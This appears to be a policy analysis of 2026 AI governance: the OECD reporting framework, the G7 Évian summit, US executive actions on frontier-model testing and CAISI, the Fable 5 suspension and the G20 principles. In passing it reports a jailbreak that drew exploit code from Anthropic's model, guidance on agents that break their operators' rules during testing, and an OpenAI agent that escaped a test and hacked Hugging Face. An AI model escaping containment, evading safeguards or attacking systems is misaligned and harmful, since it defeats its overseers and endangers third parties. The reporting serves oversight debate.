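This flexibility let very different organisations take part. Eighteen of the 24 were large enterprises, but three had fewer than ten employees, and one participant was a preparatory school in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues also found that filling in the questionnaire gave companies with mature procedures a reason to coordinate them, and could push others to improve. These benefits don't depend on anybody reading the answers, and the study found it unclear who the intended readers were. It recommended settling on an audience, making the framework better known and strengthening verification.

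Companies interviewed for earlier research had objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Their objection was reasonable, because a score based on unchecked descriptions would partly reward good writing. But without verification or scores, careful and careless developers get the same listing.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how little companies tell the public about AI risks when disclosure is voluntary. The study checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Yet experts surveyed for a companion study had placed such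 developers among those most responsible for addressing AI risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public.

### The May 2026 revision

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. Model developers, application developers and deployers now focus on the questions relevant to their role, so a firm that only uses AI no longer has to explain why questions about training do not apply to it. The new version also covers AI agents and has a simpler format for small firms. It should make reports from similar organisations easier to compare.

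It did not fix the main weakness, which is that no one checks the substance. Saeri and colleagues add that companies still do not have to state which risks they face or which measures address each one. A reader can learn that a developer has a security team, a testing programme and an ethics board, but not which risks each is meant to address.

More than 50 organisations promised in May to report under the new version. By late November the OECD had published 35 reports since the relaunch, bringing the total to 60 reports by about 44 organisations. Fewer than half of the organisations that promised to report had done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported for a second time. Mistral, the leading French developer, had promised a report but was not on the OECD's list. Meta and xAI were not on the list either.

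The host country also seems to matter. Ten of the 35 new reports came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a legal research company, whereas the first round had none from France. Japan, which had started the process, contributed the most reports to that round, with nine. Presidents and ministers can evidently help to recruit companies at home. They have had less success with some of the companies whose models carry the greatest risks, and reports from organisations such as RATP do not make up for missing reports from frontier developers.

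In a declaration on 29 May 2026, the day after the launch, the G7's digital ministers praised the revised framework. They also announced discussions with the OECD and members of the institutes' network to make different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The plan was modest but promising, because the OECD collects companies' claims and the institutes can test some of them. A company might describe its safeguards more carefully if it expected an institute to try to defeat them.

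Less than three weeks later, none of the leaders' Évian texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Brookings pointed out. The leaders had also mostly left the governance of leading AI models out of their discussions at the previous year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). The OECD could keep collecting reports without a mention. But a leader's attention might have helped with the companies that had not filed, and the heads of Mistral and of Meta's AI work were both at the Évian lunch.

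### Lunch on 17 June

France had invited the executives to a working lunch on the summit's final day. Brookings called the invitation unprecedented, but Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, points to a formal session between G7 leaders and internet executives at Deauville in 2011, which France also hosted.

Donald Trump brought his secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. Emmanuel Macron, Keir Starmer, Friedrich Merz and Mark Carney attended, as did leaders from outside the G7, including those of South Korea and Egypt. The company representatives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Executives from smaller German, British, Italian, Japanese and Indian companies also came, according to The Next Web's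 *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. None of the published lists includes anyone from a safety institute, though such lists usually leave out advisers.

The lunch was private, so the accounts of what people said vary in quality.

| Executive | Proposal | Who would lead or belong | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A forum to set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help governments cooperate | International; OpenAI said the United States could lead | An OpenAI briefing, reported by The Next Web |
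| Hassabis | A standards body | Led by the United States, in close cooperation with other democracies | His own words, quoted by Brookings |
| Amodei | A coalition with structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components, and cooperation on cyber, biological and intelligence risks | Led by the United States; the trade would exclude China | Unnamed people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC, relayed by The Next Web |

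Altman's forum comes closest to an expert safety institution. It would agree on test methods, as the institutes' network does, and assess the evidence, as Bengio's scientific report does. Hassabis wanted a standards body, which could leave the testing to others. Amodei's coalition was mainly a deal about supply. Its members would get models and chips that outsiders would not, through structured access, in which a developer or government decides who may use a powerful model and on what conditions.

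Access to AI models was a widespread concern at the summit because five days earlier the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards could be a way to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Such standards would also protect OpenAI's foreign sales, in addition to any protection they might give the public.

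Lehane described a "coalescing" of governments and companies around a standards forum for democracies. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), an OpenAI official said Carney had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. These accounts came from the company that had proposed the forum, so on their own they would be weak evidence of what the governments wanted.

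Macron's public remarks support some of these claims. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said the participants had agreed to work on a platform where a number of democracies would set common standards and share information about security. He did not describe it as American-led. He also spoke of improving regulation, a word Lehane did not use in his published remarks. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that people had to be careful with AI, but he did not mention a forum in the remarks Axios quoted.

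The summit created no new body. Macron said that ministers would meet in September to finish the work and that several leaders would also meet. Brookings's August review of the summer's summits listed declarations and discussions from Évian but no new organisation.

### What the leaders signed

The leaders adopted nine texts, none of them devoted to AI. They addressed frontier models in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors and representatives of financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which brings together officials from financial authorities, to share more information and identify good practice, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies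 to talk to "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups".

The leaders set no deadline for any of this and did not ask for a report. A safety institute might count as a relevant institution, but nobody is required to invite one.

Some readers have misread a line in the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). The leaders wrote that research and policy benefit from "impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models, for the purpose of objectively evaluating the "impact on minors' safety". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the first phrase as something the leaders unanimously agreed to, but omits the purpose.

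The full line is about the effects of chatbots and recommendation systems on children. It does not cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. The leaders promised to support research on these effects on children, and they asked ministers to assess progress on child safety online by the end of the year. They set no deadline for work on frontier models. The wording could still be a useful precedent, because governments that want impartial tests of a chatbot's effect on teenagers will find it harder to explain why they don't want impartial tests of its ability to attack a hospital.

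### Did the executives displace the institutes?

One reading of Évian is that company chiefs have replaced public experts as the leaders' advisers on AI. Both the seating and the texts support this reading. The leaders named technology companies among those to consult on frontier AI but named no testing institute. Their own ministers had included the institutes' network in a G7 declaration 19 days earlier, so this omission meets the test for agenda-setting power better than most omissions do.

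But the institutes never had a place at the G7 to lose. Leaders heard about safety testing at Bletchley and Seoul, which were part of a different series of summits, and the G7 had given the institutes' network no task before May 2026. The institutes also have other ways to reach their own leaders. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the British prime minister, and CAISI is part of Howard Lutnick's department, and Lutnick was at the lunch. Either institute may have supplied an unpublished briefing.

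Asking finance officials whether an AI-assisted attack could bring down a bank is also reasonable, because they know how payments and lending would fail. But they cannot find out whether a given model is capable of the attack without an institute's results or the developer's word. The leaders mentioned the developers but not the institutes, which looks like a mild case of bypassing.

The executives had the advantage of direct access to every leader at once. They probably know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. In most countries they also decide whether an institute may test those models, and they lose money if the result delays a launch. A prime minister who hears only from them cannot know what they left out.

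A more charitable reading is that the executives gave political support to independent testing. Altman's proposal included impartial analysis, and he warned the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Testing had become a lower priority at summits since Paris, and institute directors could not have raised the subject with Trump, Macron and Carney over a long lunch. Macron spoke of common standards afterwards.

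The published proposals include little of what an institute would need, though. In the accounts of the lunch, no executive offered a guaranteed right to test models before release or agreed that an evaluator could publish an unwelcome result without the company's consent. None is reported to have suggested giving the job to the institutes' network, which had been comparing test methods for a year and a half. A new forum would need years to gain the same experience, and its founders, perhaps including the companies, would choose its first questions.

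Whether the lunch helped independent testing therefore depends mostly on what governments do with Macron's platform. If they give the testing to the existing institutes, with a right of access, Altman's intervention will have helped those institutes considerably. A forum that relied on the companies for its technical staff and evidence would weaken the institutes.

### Enforceable standards

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wanted the leaders to accept the executives' offer but change its terms. In his July column for Brookings, he acknowledges that companies have a legitimate interest in common rules, since different rules in every country would split their market. Amodei had urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". But Wheeler distinguishes standards for how a technology works from standards for how its owners behave.

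AI companies are already writing the first kind, such as common ways for models to connect to outside software and for agents to communicate with each other. Wheeler thinks a body limited to such matters would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act. His "behavioral standards" would cover how companies use their control over models and computing power. Companies might have to let other developers connect to their systems, offer them the computing power they need and submit to audits of their conduct. Civil society would help write the standards, governments would oversee the process, and compliance would be compulsory in practice, as with FATF.

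The Hiroshima process helps Wheeler's case, since developers that preferred not to report stayed away. Saeri and colleagues' comparison with climate reporting also helps it. After the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, so compulsory disclosure seems to have changed behaviour even without a limit on emissions. Governments could start by requiring developers to answer the OECD's questions, a much smaller step than Wheeler's plan.

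The plan's weak point is enforcement, since most G7 members have no regulator with power over AI models. Countries could instead refuse to admit models that did not meet the standard. But most of the leading models are American, and the other leaders came to Évian worried about losing access to them, so a threat to shut those models out would not be very convincing. The European Union has the best chance of making the threat work, because it has a large market and already has legal powers over developers.

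Wheeler's standards also combine two difficult subjects, fair competition and model testing. Deciding whether a company treats its competitors fairly requires economists and lawyers, while the hospital finding requires people who can test a model. Governments disagree sharply about how to regulate large American technology companies, and that dispute could prevent an easier agreement on testing. The counterargument is that the subjects overlap, because if the richest developers write the testing standards, they may choose tests that only they can afford to pass.

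Binding standards might also come too early. In February 2026 the institutes had still not agreed on some basic questions about evaluation, and a law requiring today's tests could remain in force after those tests stop being useful. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give outside testers access and to disclose serious results, while letting experts choose the tests.

Besides a seat, civil society groups would need access to models and the computing power to test them. Otherwise they could question a company's claims but not check them. Participants in a dialogue that Brookings helped organise in July generally agreed that independent evaluation needs to extend beyond the safety institutes. That would require funding free of conditions set by developers.

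Finally, a G7 standard would not cover Chinese developers. Bitter sees their exclusion as the question Évian left unanswered, since it undermines any claim to universal legitimacy. American and European companies would also complain, with some reason, that the rules held back only them, and anyone could still download a capable Chinese model. The institutes can test such a model without its developer's permission, but a standard agreed among democracies would not stop its release.

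## The White House and the US testing centre

A president can reassign technical work within his own government without negotiating a text with other countries. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump put security agencies in charge of judging how well frontier models can hack, and ten days later his commerce secretary forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That autumn, technology companies signed an accord at the White House on policing themselves, and Trump created a task force under the director of national intelligence. CAISI, the civilian centre at NIST that already tested models for the US government, had a part in some of this but led none of it.

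### CAISI's agreements with developers

In May 2026 CAISI seemed to be gaining influence. It announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then, five leading American developers had agreed to show it unreleased models.

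All of these agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The centre's small budget and unstable leadership leave it poorly placed to defend its work against larger departments. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

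### What the June order changed

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn’t like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

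*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security). They had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for getting early access to models.

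The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order does not list NIST among those consulted on this decision, only among the bodies that the three lead agencies consult on the work as a whole. It does not name CAISI.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These might be power grid operators or banks. The period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release.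 A developer could offer less than 30 days, or nothing, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI, within NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director setting the threshold |
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Developers of covered models that volunteer |
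| What the tests cover | Several national security risks, including biological and chemical ones | Cyber capabilities |
| When access begins | Before release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What the public sees | Some test reports until June 2026 | Nothing by default, because the benchmarks are classified |

The order has advantages for handling the hospital finding. It directs CISA to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals to obtain. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Test results could therefore go to people who can fix the hospitals' systems, whereas CAISI would have to persuade another agency to act. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that the order relies on existing budgets,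 and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027.

The benchmark's narrow scope is a weakness. The order does not direct the NSA to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Unless another agency takes over these tests, they remain with CAISI.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model test reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

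Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI be allowed to work alongside it and publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The letter is useful evidence because Budd thought silencing CAISI was a mistake even though he supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's involvement.

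The officials were reasonably concerned about helping attackers, but the pause had no announced end. The government had completed the framework by early August, yet CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press.

The framework is also secret. White House staff went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but less sense for the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. American allies also need to know those rules to judge what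 a US review is worth.

The framework's contents are known through people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the trained parameters, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities (*Scoop*, 2026). Leaving out open models is understandable for Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer, but harder to defend for American ones, because nobody can recall an open model after release. CAISI has experience with open models from its DeepSeek evaluations, so this is one area where the new arrangement still seems to need it.

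### Have the two tracks joined?

CAISI cooperates with the security agencies. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a taskforce on national security testing that included the NSA and CISA. On 16 October 2026, CAISI and the two agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards. An agent that breaks out of a test by itself would meet this definition, but one that follows a hacker's hidden instructions would not. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find weaknesses frequently, and should restart a halted test only when their leadership is satisfied with the safeguards, as the National Law Review explains in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.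 CAISI contributed its experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

This is useful joint work on a serious problem, but it does not connect the two systems for testing models before release. The order does not require the NSA to use CAISI's results, or specify whether a developer can satisfy the framework by showing a model to CAISI. The unpublished framework may settle both points. On the public evidence so far, the staff work together but their formal responsibilities remain separate.

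On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). By October the centre, CAISI, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone.

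Lutnick sent the letter, which was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for something that did not require one before. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Trump's part in the decision is unclear.

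The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Accounts differ sharply on how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a minor bypass that exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them reproduced the exploit.

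If Anthropic's results are right, keeping Fable from foreigners would not have kept this technique from them. But Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and its account is the only detailed one that either side has published. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick said he had acted because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. That reason does not show how much the bypass would have helped those users.

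The best argument for the order is that Anthropic itself had judged the less protected version too dangerous for general release, so anything that removed Fable's safeguards would put a dangerous model in public hands. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes this point and adds that governments might well intervene if another technology posed a comparable risk. The argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked, which is the kind of question CAISI exists to answer.

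CAISI's role before the order is unclear. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI was responsible for the department's assessments. He also said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models. Neither answer shows that CAISI had examined the Amazon technique before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

CAISI's role afterwards is clearer. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that spots dangerous requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that their department had just acted against. The order could still have been right, since strong safeguards can have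 a dangerous gap. But CAISI was not publishing its evaluations, so the public heard its verdict from Anthropic, whose safeguards it had tested.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and users regained access the next day. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, which inconveniences programmers. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside them, and significant computing power. CAISI could gain a good deal from this if the government treats it as one of the designated partners.

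The order also set back testing abroad, at least in principle. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its British staff counted as foreign nationals under the directive.

### Why voluntary review may not feel voluntary

Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the models of companies that ignored the voluntary route in the June order, according to S&P Global. Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. Developers have good reason to consider both events when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

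This gives the government a power that the hospital case would require and most safety institutes lack. But the government can send a private letter without any published standard of evidence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly made policy through letters to individual companies rather than through rules that applied equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

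Because CAISI and the export control bureau belong to the same department, the commerce secretary could easily fix part of the problem by requiring a written CAISI assessment before the bureau restricts a model. In an emergency, the bureau could act first, and CAISI would have a fixed period afterwards to finish its assessment. The secretary would still make the decision, but later readers could check whether it matched the evidence.

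Meanwhile, Anthropic is drafting the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is a severity scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but the companies that will be scored are choosing them. It would be more natural for a standards agency such as NIST to write the scale.

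### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

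Auditors could do some good, because a company may take its promise to secure its test environments more seriously if an outsider will check. The OECD's unchecked questionnaires show what happens when nobody does. But a company normally chooses and pays its auditor. Such an auditor would not be independent by Adan and colleagues' definition unless it had secure funding and could publish an unwelcome result. An audit of controls may also show that a company has a testing procedure but not whether its newest model can attack a hospital.

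None of the accord's reported terms has CAISI conduct audits or set audit standards. The signatories also differ from the companies in CAISI's testing programme. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed but was not among the five developers in CAISI's May announcement. Companies could reasonably be unsure which of these commitments matters most to the government.

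### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social media site. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

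The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report would be due around 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter also requires the group to review how the government learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to suggest better responses under existing powers. Good recommendations on this could help the hospital finding reach somebody with authority. Because those responses must rely on existing powers, the group is less likely to recommend a legal right to test models.

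Trump named no one from CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department among the group's leaders. He also named no one from the Treasury or CISA, two of the three agencies he had put in charge of frontier models in June. The group may have members he did not name. Trump said it would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but did not mention scientists or testers.

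Clayton is a lawyer with no background in technology. He once ran a large regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can make agencies share information without technical expertise, but he needs somebody to tell him which technical warnings are sound. AFP reported that the president is still advised by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both know the industry well, but Huang has a commercial interest in it because his company sells the chips that AI developers depend on.

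By 8 November the White House said that Trump had formally established the group. He had also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on AI risks. The same Associated Press article reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

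### Civilian testers and security experts

The case that Trump sidelined civilian evaluators is strong. The June order gave the leading role to other agencies even though CAISI already had agreements with the main developers. Officials then stopped CAISI from publishing, and it had no permanent director when the task force was formed. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the informal reporting arrangement could let the White House alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. No evidence has emerged that it has done so, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because an informal arrangement leaves few records.

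Others told the agency that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI benefited from a similar connection to Rishi Sunak, although he gave it a public mandate and a much larger budget.

The security agencies can also do things that CAISI cannot. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. It can test a model against real, unrepaired flaws that no civilian institute could safely publish. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to strengthen their defences. These are good reasons to involve both agencies from the beginning when a finding concerns hospital networks.

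The NSA is also a customer for the technology it is judging. It has used Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Center for AI Safety. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model has less reason than CAISI to recommend delaying it, though it may still assess the model honestly, and users often understand a tool's dangers best. The NSA's results are also classified, so nobody outside government can check them.

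The June order bypassed CAISI on cyber testing but did not bypass experts, because the NSA has some of the best cyber experts in the world. This reasoning does not extend to biological weapons or loss of control, where the NSA has no obvious advantage. The Fable order may have come closer to bypassing government experts entirely. If Lutnick acted on Amazon's report before CAISI had checked it, his technical evidence came from a company that both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The accord leaves much of the checking to auditors outside government, and the value of the new task force will depend on whom Clayton consults.

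CAISI also represents the United States in the institutes' network. If the most important American tests stay classified, the British government may still learn of a serious finding, because the NSA has shared intelligence with its British counterpart for decades. Kenya and Singapore have no such arrangement and will probably learn less.

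## The G20 principles against new AI regulators

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, which gave the Trump administration a chance to persuade other governments not to set up new AI regulators. On 2 September, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The official text contains no promise to avoid new AI regulators, although several news reports said the ministers had agreed to this. Opponents of a new regulator can still cite the text.

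### What the United States wanted

The administration had taken a similar position at home. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). Just before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI development (Rozen, 2026). Rozen had also seen the speech prepared for Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who planned to argue that governments should not treat every new technology as an entirely new policy problem. However, Kratsios had said at a G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal that complete deregulation would also keep people from getting the full benefits of AI, as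 Fox News reported.

The United States was asking other countries to rule out new AI regulators while its own officials were still debating one, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The proposed regulator was modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks opposed the idea and told the ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. A White House spokesperson dismissed the reports of division as fake news.

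### Who attended

Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted the meeting. China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, and the European Commission sent Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology. Press reports name eight outside speakers, none of whom works for a safety institute. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Tom Brown of Anthropic and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir were due to appear in person, while Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis and Sacks spoke by video.

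Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Business Standard's *G20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issue* reported that South Africa had been excluded and that other members objected, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim. The ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", wording that does not cover an absent member.

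The agreement was still unusually broad, because it included China and Russia. China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers that week, objecting to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Since China was willing to object, it probably saw little in the Carolina Principles that would constrain it.

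### What the ministers agreed

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists 24 aims, grouped under research, commercialisation and adoption. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it. A Bloomberg report published by Business Standard summarised the main points for AI but differs from the official text in important ways.

| Subject | Bloomberg's summary | Official text |
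|---|---|---|
| New regulators | Avoid creating new bodies to govern AI | No clause on new bodies; new regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" |
| Sector rules | Use sector-specific approaches | Apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate" |
| Vetting with industry | Governments and companies should work together more closely to vet new technologies | Supervised trials, shared test facilities and early use of voluntary, industry-led standards; no joint vetting body |
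| Cost of delay | Take account of what delayed adoption could cost | Consider this cost "among other factors" |

The American demand may have disappeared before the ministers arrived. Kratsios's prepared speech already used the milder wording about reserving new regulation for novel considerations. Either negotiators had removed a stronger clause by then, or the United States had made the demand only in conversation. It is impossible to tell which without an earlier draft.

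On standards, the ministers preferred rules that specify a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. This suits AI fairly well, since the best safeguards change quickly. In a longer statement adopted at the same meeting, the G20 (2026) affirmed that consumers will decide through market competition which AI models best meet their needs. Customers can judge whether a model translates well, but they have much less reason to reject a model because it can attack a hospital, since the patients who would suffer may never have used it.

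The passages closest to joint vetting concern regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company test a product under supervision and exempts the company from some rules. A hospital might use an AI system to read scans for a small group of patients, and the regulator would use the results to improve its rules. The ministers wanted faster approval for such trials because "supervised environments carry lower risk". That claim is reasonable for the scan reader but doubtful for the most capable AI agents, since in July an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

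### Why a non-binding text can matter

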